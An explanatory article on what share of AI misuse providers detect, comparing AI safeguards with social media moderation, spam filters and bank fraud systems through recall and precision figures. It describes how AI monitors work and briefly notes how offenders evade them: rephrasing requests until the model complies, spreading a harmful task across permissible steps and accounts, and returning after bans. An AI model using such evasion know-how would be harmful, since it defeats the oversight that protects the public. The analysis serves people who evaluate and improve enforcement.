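# How much AI misuse do providers catch, and does partial enforcement still work?

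## What does it mean to catch a given share of misuse?

AI misuse enforcement is the work AI companies do to keep people from using their models for fraud, hacking, weapons development and other harm. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publish rules for their services. Misuse is use that breaks those rules and either aims at harm or would help someone cause it. The companies screen conversations automatically, have staff review some of the flagged conversations, and close offending accounts. They publish counts of the accounts they close but almost nothing about the misuse they miss.

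The missing figure is the catch rate, the share of all misuse that a provider acts on. Social media platforms, email services and banks have had the same problem for longer, with trolls, spammers and card thieves, and some have measured how much they miss. Their figures can help in judging AI providers, but only if the rates count the same thing at the same point in the process.

### The safeguards, in order

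The model itself is the first safeguard. Developers train it to decline harmful requests, and each refusal applies to a single request, based on the conversation so far. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released that September, the company can also switch the model to a stricter setting for accounts it considers higher-risk.

A classifier is a model that scores a message, a conversation or an account for a type of violation. When it runs on live traffic, it is also called a monitor. OpenAI runs a two-stage check on every conversation. A fast classifier looks for biological, chemical or cyber topics. If it finds one, a slower model, trained to reason about the rules, matches the response to a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers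 passing through it as it writes. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system withholds the text until a separate check clears or blocks it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that the company can respond to a suspected attempt at spam or malware by adding instructions that steer Claude's reply, and that it stops the reply entirely only in a narrow set of cases.

Human reviewers then check some of the flagged conversations. They read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance" (OpenAI, *Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). For example, a thriller writer and someone planning an attack can type the same question.

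Providers ban an account based on its record. OpenAI can also take lesser measures, such as monitoring an account more closely or removing some capabilities. It calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because such enforcement can affect security researchers whose defensive work resembles an attack. When OpenAI bans someone, it tries to close their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones.

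Threat intelligence teams investigate groups and whole operations. They compare odd account behaviour with outside evidence, such as hacker forums and industry reports, and look for patterns that the automated systems miss. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) include suspected state espionage, extortion crews and commercial spyware vendors. Anthropic notes that these cases "aren't typical misuse", so we can't estimate a catch rate from them.

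The share of misuse a provider catches depends heavily on whether refusals count as catches. Suppose users send 100 harmful requests, the model refuses 90, and the provider detects five of the ten that the model answers. The provider caught 95% of the requests if refusals count, but 50% of the misuse that got past the model. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) separates the two, with training under "safety-by-design" and detection under "safety by operation". The separation is useful because an offender who rephrases a request until the model complies can generate many refusals, each of which raises the catch rate that includes refusals.

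### Recall, precision and the trouble with accuracy

A detector that sorts cases into violations and everything else can produce four outcomes:

- True positive (TP): a violation that it flags.
- False positive (FP): an innocent case that it flags.
- False negative (FN): a violation that it misses.
- True negative (TN): an innocent case that it leaves alone.

The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

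- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of violations that the detector flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are correct.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of innocent cases that the detector flags.
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all cases that are violations.

The catch rate is recall measured for the whole provider rather than for one detector, so it also depends on what happens after a detector flags a violation. If a detector has a recall of 80% and reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of the real violations it flags, the catch rate is 60%.

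A filter can have high accuracy and still miss most of what it is meant to catch. Accuracy, the measure most people would ask for first, is the share of all decisions that are correct: (TP + TN) divided by the total. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) tested a crude filter, built from ten keywords associated with toxic language, on 1.7 million comments from news sites that human raters had already labelled. About 100,000 of the comments, or 5.9%, were toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, of which about 33,000 were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, although its precision was 58% and its recall only 33%.

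The filter left two thirds of the toxic comments up, but its headline score still looked excellent. On the same data, a filter that removed nothing would have scored about 94%, because 94% of the comments were harmless.

Of the comments that the filter left up, 4.1% were toxic. Wei and colleagues call this the false negative rate, but that term more often means the share of violations missed, which here is 67%. A reader who confuses the two will conclude that the filter caught 96% of toxic comments, when it caught 33%.

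### Why providers do not simply flag more

The rarer violations are, the harder it is to flag them without also flagging many innocent conversations. Suppose a provider has 10 million conversations, 1,000 of which violate its rules. Its classifier catches 800 of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent conversations, or about 10,000. Of the roughly 10,800 flagged conversations, 800 are real violations, a precision of about 7%.

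| | Keyword filter of Wei and colleagues (measured, rounded) | Imaginary provider (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1.7 million comments | 10 million conversations |
| True positives | 33,000 | 800 |
| False negatives | 67,000 (derived) | 200 |
| False positives | 24,000 (derived) | about 10,000 |
| Prevalence | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| Recall | 33% | 80% |
| Precision | 58% | 7% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% (derived) | 0.1% |
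| Accuracy | nearly 95% | 99.9% |

The imaginary classifier is much the better detector, with more than twice the recall of the keyword filter and a fraction of its false positive rate. More than nine in ten of its flags are still wrong, because innocent conversations outnumber violations by about 10,000 to one. The general relation is:

Precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

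For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one flag per 12,500 innocent conversations.

A provider that wants to catch more misuse can lower the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a conversation. Suppose this raises recall from 80% to 95% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. The provider catches 150 more violations but also flags 90,000 more innocent conversations, or 600 for each additional violation caught. If each flagged conversation takes five minutes to review, the reviewers' workload grows from 900 hours to about 8,400.

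If the system blocks automatically instead, users have harmless requests blocked by mistake. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious, that harmless requests sometimes triggered them, and that it wanted to reduce false positives. A two-stage design like OpenAI's eases the problem because the slower, more thorough model checks only what the fast one flags. The second stage can throw out false positives, but it can't recover a violation that the first stage missed.

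### Messages, accounts and people

These ratios can be calculated for any unit, and the choice of unit can completely change the answer. Wei and colleagues point out that the natural unit is posts or comments on Reddit, videos on YouTube, and perhaps views on Snapchat, where most content is private. An AI provider can count messages, conversations, accounts or offenders (the people or groups behind the misuse).

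If a provider bans nine of one offender's ten accounts, it has caught 90% of the misuse, counted by account. The share of offenders stopped may be zero, because the tenth account still works. The share of harmful messages depends on how many each account sent. If the nine banned accounts sent ten each before their bans and the tenth sent 910, only 9% of the harmful messages came from accounts on which the provider acted.

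Sometimes the offender is using someone else's account. Anthropic describes attackers who stole the keys that companies' software uses to connect to AI services, then used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Disabling a stolen key cuts off the thief's access, but the customer who holds the account is also a victim.

Counting by message also has a flaw, because it can miss harm spread over many messages. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful whole. No single message in such a campaign breaks a rule, so a message classifier could catch every message that does and still miss the campaign. Anthropic gave this as its reason for starting to keep customers' data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing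 each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not enough when the most sophisticated misuse runs across many sessions and accounts.

The best unit for measuring the share of misuse caught depends on the harm. A spammer's damage grows with volume, so it makes sense to count messages or money. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only a few successful conversations, so it is better to count people, even though they are much harder to count than messages.

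### Detecting, blocking, banning and stopping

"Catching" misuse can mean that the provider noticed it, withheld the answer or closed the account, or that the harm did not happen. A provider can detect misuse, withhold answers and close accounts, but it often cannot stop the harm.

In February 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people and then herself (CP24, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that would have led OpenAI to alert the police. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it discovered that the shooter had used a second account only after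 her name became public.

OpenAI correctly flagged the shooter's first account, had a person review it, and banned it in June 2025. A tally of accounts would include this as a success at every step, yet the shooting still happened. O'Leary did not describe what the shooter did with the second account, so the case does not establish that OpenAI missed further misuse, or that catching it would have changed anything.

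Less severe cases have the same structure. Anthropic (2025) banned someone who was using Claude to build a tool for breaking into security cameras with leaked passwords, but said it did not know whether the person had deployed it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably from Russia, had returned and was using ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. Speed also matters. In one intrusion Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, so a ban the next morning would have come too late for that victim.

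### The misuse nobody saw

Precision is fairly easy to measure by sampling flagged cases and checking how many are real violations. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires counting the violations the detector missed, which human reviewers may never see. OpenAI states, for instance, that expert review in its child-safety work "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse".

Suppose two providers each handle 10 million conversations and act on 800 that violate their rules. The first has 1,000 violating conversations in total, so it catches 80% of them, while the second has 8,000 and catches 10%. Reviewers at both companies see the same number of real cases and roughly the same number of false alarms, so they can't tell from what they review what share their company catches.

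Enforcement totals do not show what share of misuse a provider catches either. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *Transparency Hub*, but that total can include people who broke other terms, such as the policy on supported regions, and it comes with no estimate of how many violating accounts stayed open. A higher count next year could reflect more misuse, better detection or a change in the rules. Social media platforms publish a proactive rate, which is the share of removed items that they found before any user reported them. That rate also leaves out violating items they never removed.

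Providers learn about some hidden misuse from outsiders. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and ended with the company disrupting a Cambodia-based network that had used ChatGPT for romance and investment fraud. Such tips show that providers miss some misuse, but not how much. A provider can estimate the amount by checking random samples of unflagged conversations or by sending known violations through its live system as tests. These estimates cover only misuse that a reviewer would recognise on reading it, and a scammer's request to polish a friendly message may look like anyone else's.

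## What share of rule-breaking do social media platforms remove?

Facebook's staff estimated that the company removed less than 5% of hate speech, while in public the company was reporting a figure of about 95%. Outsiders know about the estimate because Frances Haugen, a product manager on the company's civic integrity team, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research before she left in May 2021 and later leaked them. Her lawyers included the estimate in one of at least eight complaints they filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US agency that regulates what listed companies tell investors.

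Both figures can be correct. The public one was the proactive rate, which leaves out everything the company missed.

### The leaked estimates

In the earliest leaked estimate, from 2019, a senior engineer and research scientist at Facebook wrote that the company's automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform, according to a Wall Street Journal article partly republished by Fox Business as *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. The engineer expected that getting beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term would be very difficult without a major change in strategy.

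In March 2021 another team reached a similar result and put the share at 3–5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. The team still called Facebook "the best in the world at it", as quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*.

Erin Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes a leaked memo that calls "less than 5%" an optimistic estimate, because earlier and more rigorous attempts had come out closer to 3%. A study of Afghanistan found that Facebook acted on only 0.23% of hate speech there. According to an internal document in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, much anti-Muslim content in Hindi and Bengali was never flagged because Facebook lacked classifiers for those languages.

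The quoted passages do not explain how the staff made these estimates, but Kissane gives a likely account. To train a classifier, a company has to pay people to label samples of posts. It can use the same samples to estimate the total amount of hate speech, including posts that nobody flagged. Dividing the amount removed by that total gives the catch rate.

Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform* (2020). If that was 3–5% of the total, users posted roughly 440 million to 740 million pieces in those three months. This estimate is only accurate to an order of magnitude because it combines a count from 2020 with a rate from 2021.

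It is also unclear what the staff were counting. The Journal describes a share of views, while the memos that Kissane quotes refer to hate speech "posted to Facebook". The two can differ a lot, because a rate based on views leaves out posts that Facebook deletes before anyone sees them. The Journal also refers only to automated systems, whereas "we're deleting" in one memo could include removals by human reviewers. Still, the memo about hate speech posted gives the same range as the Journal's figure for views, so the result probably doesn't depend on the unit.

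The leaked evidence is selective. Kissane points out that the public has mostly seen passages that contradict the company's statements, without any dissenting views its staff may have held. But several documents, written by different people over about two years, put the removal rate for hate speech at 5% or less, and no published passage gives a higher figure.

### Why the rate was so low

Facebook had set a high bar for deleting posts automatically. One memo describes the standard approach, in which people label 100,000 pieces of content and a classifier trained on those labels deletes posts at 95% precision, meaning that 95% of the posts it deletes break the rules. The memo's author thought this approach was "never going to make much of a dent".

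The rarity of hate speech explains why. It made up about 0.1% of views on Facebook in late 2020. If it also made up 0.1% of posts, a million posts would include 1,000 hateful ones. A classifier that correctly deletes 40 of those can wrongly delete only two of the other 999,000 posts if at least 95% of its deletions are to be correct. A classifier can be that precise with open slurs and threats, but it will make more mistakes with irony, coded language, and posts that quote an insult to condemn it.

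The engineer behind the 2% estimate gave a similar explanation in a post described in Gizmodo's *Facebook Struggles to Stop Hate Speech and Will Continue to Do so*. He wrote that the rules were complex and hard to apply consistently, and that the nuances of hate speech made it easy both to miss violations and to flag innocent posts.

Facebook could have deleted far more hate speech if it had accepted more wrongful deletions, so the 3–5% removal rate reflects that choice as well as the limits of 2021 technology. Language models are much better now, and a classifier built today should catch more at the same precision. The estimates are therefore better evidence of how enforcement works under a strict precision requirement than of what current classifiers can do.

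### How 4% becomes 97.5%

According to Meta's *Proactive rate*, the company calculates its proactive rate only from content it acted on, so the rate can be high even when Meta catches very little of the content that breaks its rules.

Suppose users publish 1,000 violating posts. The platform removes 40 of them, 39 before anyone reports them and one after a user report. The proactive rate is 39/40, or 97.5%. Recall is 40/1,000, or 4%. The proactive rate is much higher because it leaves out the 960 posts that stay up.

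Facebook's published rate for hate speech rose quickly. It was 23.6% in the last quarter of 2017, when users still found most of what the company removed, according to Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020). By the third quarter of 2020 it was about 95%, and in 2021 it passed 97%. Part of the rise came from better detection. But a platform can also raise its proactive rate by listening less to its users, as in this invented example:

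| | Before | After the platform discourages reports |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removed before any report | 39 | 39 |
| Removed after a user's report | 39 | 1 |
| Proactive rate | 50% | 97.5% |
| Recall | 7.8% | 4% |

The detectors perform exactly as well as before and the platform removes about half as much, yet its headline figure nearly doubles.

Something like this happened at Facebook, though no one has published the size of the effect. In 2019 the company cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. According to the Journal, these changes made the company more dependent on automated enforcement and inflated the technology's apparent success in the public statistics. The NZ Herald reports that Facebook also decided that year to spend less on human moderation.

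This claim is easy to misstate, even for Facebook's chief executive. On April 10, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that AI flagged 99% of "the ISIS and Al Qaida content that we take down" before any person saw it. The next day he told a House committee that AI could identify and take down 99% of such content "in our system". He had given the Senate a proactive rate, but he made a claim about recall to the House and gave no evidence for it.

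Zuckerberg was more careful in 2020. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), drawing on the leaked documents, reported that he told Congress the company removed 94% of the hate speech "it finds". Journalists often left out that qualification. Kissane lists several outlets that said in 2020 that Facebook caught about 95% of hate speech.

Platforms still lead with the proactive rate. TikTok reported a rate of 99.1% for the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide that quarter, about 0.5% of all uploads. We can't tell from these numbers whether another 0.1% or another 5% of uploads broke the rules and stayed up.

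### Facebook's reply: prevalence and demotion

Facebook responded to the leak by arguing that people were looking at the wrong measure, and did not publish a higher catch rate. Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president of integrity, wrote that what matters is how much hate speech people see. He reported in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that hate speech made up about 0.05% of content viewed, after falling by almost half in three quarters. He also acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

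Facebook also objected, through its spokesman Andy Stone, that the leaked percentages left out demotion, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021). When Facebook's systems flag a post as possibly hateful, but without enough certainty to delete it, the company shows it to fewer people.

This defence is reasonable when it comes to harm. Much of the damage from a hateful post depends on how many people see it, so cutting its audience by 90% achieves a good part of what deletion would. It is also harder to make prevalence look better than it is than to do so with the proactive rate, because prevalence includes posts the detectors missed.

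But prevalence can't replace a catch rate. Imagine two platforms where five in every 10,000 views are of hate speech. Without enforcement, the first would have had 10 such views per 10,000 and the second 5.2. The first platform prevented half of the exposure and the second about 4%, yet both report a prevalence of 0.05%. To tell them apart, we would need to know how much hate speech people would have seen without enforcement.

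The prevalence of hate speech on Facebook fell from about 0.1% to 0.05% within three quarters, and Rosen credited improved AI systems with a significant portion of the drop. If enforcement had caused all of it, the measures added in that period would have prevented about half of the views of hate speech. Demotion would then have done much more than deletion, and the leaked estimates would seriously understate the effect of Facebook's enforcement. But prevalence also falls when people post less hate speech or spend more time on harmless videos, and Rosen gave no figure for the views that demotion prevented.

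Exposure can also be far higher than the 0.05% global average in countries where Facebook barely enforces its rules. In Afghanistan, it acted on about one hateful post in 400. The Journal reports that the accounts behind demoted posts went unpunished.

This defence is even weaker for an AI provider. Facebook can show a post to fewer people, but a harmful chatbot answer may need only one reader to do harm, the person who asked for it. The provider can't reduce that audience, though it can withhold the answer or make it less useful.

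### What platforms now report in Europe

European law has since required platforms to publish figures they used to keep private. Until 2025, each company chose its own format for the reports the Digital Services Act requires. Companies now use common templates, and the first reports to use them came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The templates include accuracy, precision and recall.

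*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of the eight largest social media platforms in the EU for the second half of 2025. Most platforms reported nearly perfect performance. The main exceptions were the recall figures from Facebook (52%), Instagram (73%) and YouTube (0.15%).

These numbers look like what was missing in 2021, but whether they are depends on which posts each platform used to calculate them. A random sample of everything users post includes violations that nobody noticed. If a platform tests its classifier only on posts it had already flagged or removed, the test leaves those violations out, so recall will almost automatically be high.

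The reported figures contain a clue. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine how common violations were among the cases tested:

Share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The formula divides the share of all decisions that were wrong by the number of wrong decisions per violation. Wrong decisions include both missed violations and false alarms. For the keyword filter that Wei and colleagues tested on news comments, the formula gives 5.9%, which is the true share of toxic comments in their data. The last column below shows the result for each platform.

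| Platform | Accuracy (self-reported) | Precision (self-reported) | Recall (self-reported) | Violations among cases tested (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% (rounded) | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |
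| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 75% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

It is very unlikely that three quarters of everything on X or Pinterest breaks the rules. These companies probably calculated their figures from posts their systems or users had already flagged, or oversampled suspicious posts without correcting for it. Either way, X's recall of 98.7% doesn't mean that X catches 98.7% of the violations on its platform. Facebook and Instagram, in contrast, seem to have used cases that were overwhelmingly innocent, as a sample of ordinary posts would be.

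The derived column assumes that each platform calculated accuracy, precision and recall on the same cases. Snapchat can't have done so, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%, and it reported 84%. It may have averaged results from different countries or combined separate tests.

### TikTok and YouTube

TikTok's recall appears to be the share of its removals that software made without a human reviewer. Social Media Today, citing TikTok's announcement, reported that automated systems had handled 93.8% of violating content without human review and that 97.6% of automated decisions had been correct. These figures exactly match the recall and precision in the table. The derived share of violations also supports this reading, because if about 96% of the cases were violations, TikTok tested on very few ordinary videos.

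On that reading, the figure measures the share of removals that are automated. In the earlier example of 1,000 violating posts, a platform that removed 40, all but two or three of them automatically, would score about as well as TikTok despite missing 960.

Platforms published a second round of harmonised reports in August 2026, covering the first half of the year. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported removing around 104 million items, 94.1% of them automatically. It also reported employing 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Replacing reviewers with software raises the automated share of removals even if the platform misses as much rule-breaking as before.

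The number of removals is also hard to interpret. TikTok's half-yearly total for the EU rose from 27.8 million in the first half of 2025, the figure in TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), to about 112 million in the second half. We can't attribute this fourfold increase to better enforcement because the later total was the first to include comments, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*.

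YouTube's figure for user content, 0.15%, is too low to be believable as a catch rate. The company reported taking about 30 million actions against user content in the EU on its own initiative during those six months. If automated systems took most of those actions, and they covered only 0.15% of all violations, users would have posted about 20 billion violating items, or more than 40 for each of YouTube's 479 million monthly users in the EU.

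Trujillo and colleagues don't explain the 0.15% figure. YouTube may have counted only a narrow class of automated decisions as catches but compared them with every violation in the sample. The 99.96% figure for ads probably comes from a different kind of test, since violations made up more than half of the cases. So the gap doesn't mean that YouTube protects advertising and ignores everything else.

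### How far to trust the Facebook and Instagram figures

Facebook's 52% and Instagram's 73% are therefore the most credible of the published rates. Facebook's 52% in 2025 isn't directly comparable with its 4% in 2021, because the leaked estimates cover only hate speech and incitement, which are among the hardest categories, while the European figure covers violations of every kind. More than three quarters of the entries that Facebook's parent company submitted to the EU's public database of moderation decisions concern accounts rather than posts, so easier targets may explain much of the higher rate.

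Recall also depends on what the rules prohibit. Suppose a platform catches 52 of 100 violations, then allows 40 of the posts it had been missing. Its recall rises from 52% to 87% (52 out of 60), even though it removes no more posts than before. Meta loosened its approach to moderation in this period. The Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that changes to Meta's policies and approach cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, according to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*. A lower volume can mean fewer mistakes, fewer rules or more missed violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* introduced a worldwide figure for precision, which helps assess mistaken removals but not missed violations.

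Trujillo and colleagues found that the totals in platforms' reports often don't match the records of individual moderation decisions that platforms must send to the EU database. For actions taken on their own initiative under their terms of service, LinkedIn reported 4 million but sent records of about 150,000, and Snapchat reported almost 20 million but sent records of about 700,000. Facebook's and Instagram's totals differed from their records by less than 10%, which is another reason to take their figures more seriously than the rest. All of the recall figures are still self-reported, and Trujillo and colleagues advise against comparing platforms without further checks.

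### Which figures help with AI providers

The leaked Facebook estimates are the most useful comparison, despite their age. Staff made them for internal use and tried to count the violations nobody noticed. The estimates also cover a kind of content that is hard to judge without context. Much AI misuse, such as a romance scammer's request for a friendly message, is hard to judge for the same reason. If a provider closes accounts only when it is nearly certain of misuse, we should expect it to miss a large share of such cases.

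The 52% and 73% figures are more useful for a provider's whole mix of violations, including the obvious ones. They measure how well automated systems detect violations, which is only one step in stopping an offender. The comparison should exclude proactive rates and the recall figures from TikTok, X, Pinterest, Snapchat and YouTube.

AI providers also differ from Facebook in some ways that raise the rate and others that lower it. A provider sees the whole conversation, often including what the user is trying to do, and can block a single answer without closing the account. A mistaken block harms an innocent user less than a ban, so the provider can act on weaker evidence. This should let it catch a larger share than Facebook did with automatic deletion at 95% precision.

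On the other hand, AI providers get much less help from their users than social media platforms do. In late 2017, user reports led Facebook to about three quarters of the hate speech it removed. Someone who sees a hateful post may report it, but a fraudster who gets a good phishing email out of a chatbot has no reason to. The victim may report the email to a bank or an email service without learning that AI wrote it.

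## How much do spam filters and fraud systems catch?

Email services and banks hear from victims every day, and they report much higher catch rates than the ones in Facebook's leaked memos. Google claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam. British banks calculate that they stop 70% of the money that thieves try to take without the account holder's permission. The catch rate for money laundering looks closer to Facebook's rate for hate speech. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimates that authorities seize about 2–4% of what organised crime makes.

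Google counts messages, the banks count money that thieves tried to steal, and Europol counts criminal income, so their rates differ partly because they measure different things. Much of the remaining difference depends on whether anyone tells the defenders what they missed.

### What Gmail's 99.9% counts

According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail stops over 99.9% of spam, malware and phishing attempts before they reach the user. Phishing messages imitate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Google was already making this claim in February 2019, when Gmail had 1.5 billion users, according to CircleID's *Gmail is blocking 100 million more spam messages every day with AI* (2019). Another Google announcement, which Security Affairs quotes, refers to keeping threats out of "Gmail inboxes", so Google probably counts a message sent to the spam folder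 as blocked.

A small miss rate still lets through a lot of spam because the volume is enormous. *Understanding differences between corporate and consumer Gmail threats* (Zand and Eranti, 2017) reports that Google stopped over 10 million unsafe or unwanted emails a minute, or more than 14 billion a day. Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks* gives a similar average of about 15 billion a day and describes it as 99.9% of the total. The remaining 0.1% is about 15 million messages a day.

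Across 1.5 billion users, 15 million missed messages a day is one per person every 100 days, which most people would tolerate. But if one in 10,000 of those messages tricked someone into giving up a password, criminals would get into 1,500 accounts a day.

When a catch rate is this close to 100%, a small change in it can also mean a large change in how much spam gets through. In 2019 Google announced that a new machine-learning system was blocking close to 100 million more spam messages a day. If those messages had been reaching inboxes before, and the new system still missed 15 million a day, the old one would have missed about 115 million. Its catch rate would have been about 99.2%, though this figure is rough because it combines volumes from different years. Google would have cut the spam in inboxes by almost nine tenths while raising its catch rate by less than one percentage point.

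Counting by message also gives most of the weight to the easiest cases. Suppose a spammer sends a million copies of a crude advert for pills, and Gmail blocks them all. Another criminal sends 500 personalised emails to company accountants, and half get through. The filter has caught 99.975% of all these messages, but only half of the ones most likely to do serious damage.

Google doesn't say publicly how it counts the spam it misses. Recipients' reports give it a steady supply of labelled spam, but people who believe a phishing email don't report it. The 99.9% is therefore best read as the share Google blocks of the spam that somebody eventually recognises. Google also gives no false positive rate with this figure, which matters because a filter could score 100% by blocking all email.

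Independent testers avoid part of this problem by using trap addresses, which belong to nobody, so every message sent to them is spam. Virus Bulletin, a British testing company, runs commercial filters on this spam and mixes in legitimate mail to count false positives. Most of the filters it tests block over 99% of the spam. However, trap addresses mainly attract bulk mail, so a high score is weak evidence that a filter would catch an email written for one person.

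### How a bank checks a card payment

When someone types card details into a shop's website, the shop's payment company asks the bank that issued the card to approve the charge. The bank has to answer almost immediately. Its software scores the payment by comparing details such as the amount, the shop and the device with the cardholder's usual behaviour and with known frauds. The bank approves payments with low scores and declines those with very high ones. For scores in between, it can ask the customer for further proof of identity, such as a one-time passcode sent to their phone.

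A customer who notices a payment they didn't make will usually dispute it to get their money back. The bank refunds them and may reclaim the money from the shop's side through a chargeback. The bank also learns from the dispute that it approved a fraudulent payment (a false negative), and it can use that label to train its software. Banks get much of this information from their customers for free, whereas Facebook had to pay people to find the hate speech its classifiers missed.

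These labels have flaws. Some customers never check their statements, and some dispute purchases they really made. A declined payment doesn't lead to a dispute, so the bank learns that it blocked an honest customer only if the customer confirms the payment or complains.

### Theft without the customer's permission

UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, publishes the most useful figures because it reports prevented fraud as well as losses. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) covers 2025 and separates unauthorised fraud, in which a thief makes the payment, from authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the customer into making it.

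| Type of fraud, UK, 2025 | Prevented (reported) | Lost (reported) | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | £1,333m | £595m | 69% (derived) |
| Online, phone and mobile banking | £240m | £104m | 70% (reported) |
| Cheques | £107m | £4m | 96% (reported) |
| All unauthorised fraud | £1,680m | £703m | 70% (reported) |
| Authorised fraud | no total given | £576m | unknown |

The rate has improved slowly. For cards, which make up most of the total, the same calculation gives 61% for 2016. The newest figures, in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), show that banks prevented £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026 and lost £343.5 million, again a rate of 70%.

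Losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5% in 2025, but confirmed cases rose by 11% to 3.8 million. The average loss in a card fraud case has fallen from £410 in 2015 to £158, partly because passcodes and similar checks make large thefts harder. Criminals have responded by stealing smaller amounts from more people. We can't calculate what share of fraud attempts banks stop, because UK Finance counts a case only if someone lost money.

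European regulators publish a different measure, fraud as a share of all payments. Fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) came to €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of payments, according to joint figures from the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority (ECB, 2025). Kiprinform's *Cyprus reports rise in fraudulent payment transactions in first half of 2025* gives a more recent figure for the euro area of €1.7 billion for that half-year, up 6%.

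The 0.002% is a prevalence, so, like Facebook's figure for views of hate speech, it doesn't measure what share the banks caught. But the European figures do offer some evidence of how well one safeguard works. Since 2020, EU law has required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, so customers must prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. The ECB found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law doesn't require this check. If the check explained the whole difference, it would prevent about 94% of card fraud. The true effect is probably smaller, since payments abroad are riskier anyway and some criminals will have moved to places without the check.

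### When the customer makes the payment

Authentication can confirm who is paying, but not whether someone is deceiving them. In a romance scam, the real account holder logs in from their usual phone, enters the right passcode and sends the money willingly. The bank sees a valid customer, much as an AI provider may see only an ordinary request for help with a message.

These scams are now a large part of payment fraud. In the UK, losses from payments that victims authorised rose by 19% in 2025, and were 22% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. In the European Economic Area, transfers made by manipulated payers made up more than half of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn as scams overtake security controls* (2025).

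The 70% rate leaves all of this out. Adding the authorised losses for 2025 to the total lowers the banks' share of prevented fraud to 57%. That figure is too low for both kinds of fraud together, because it doesn't count some scams that banks stop. For instance, UK Finance runs a scheme that trains branch staff to call the police when a customer seems to be paying a criminal, and it credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of theft in 2025. In one case, two customers who had already paid £16,000 for work on their gutters came in to withdraw another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. The staff member noticed that something was wrong, which software checking only the withdrawal might have missed.

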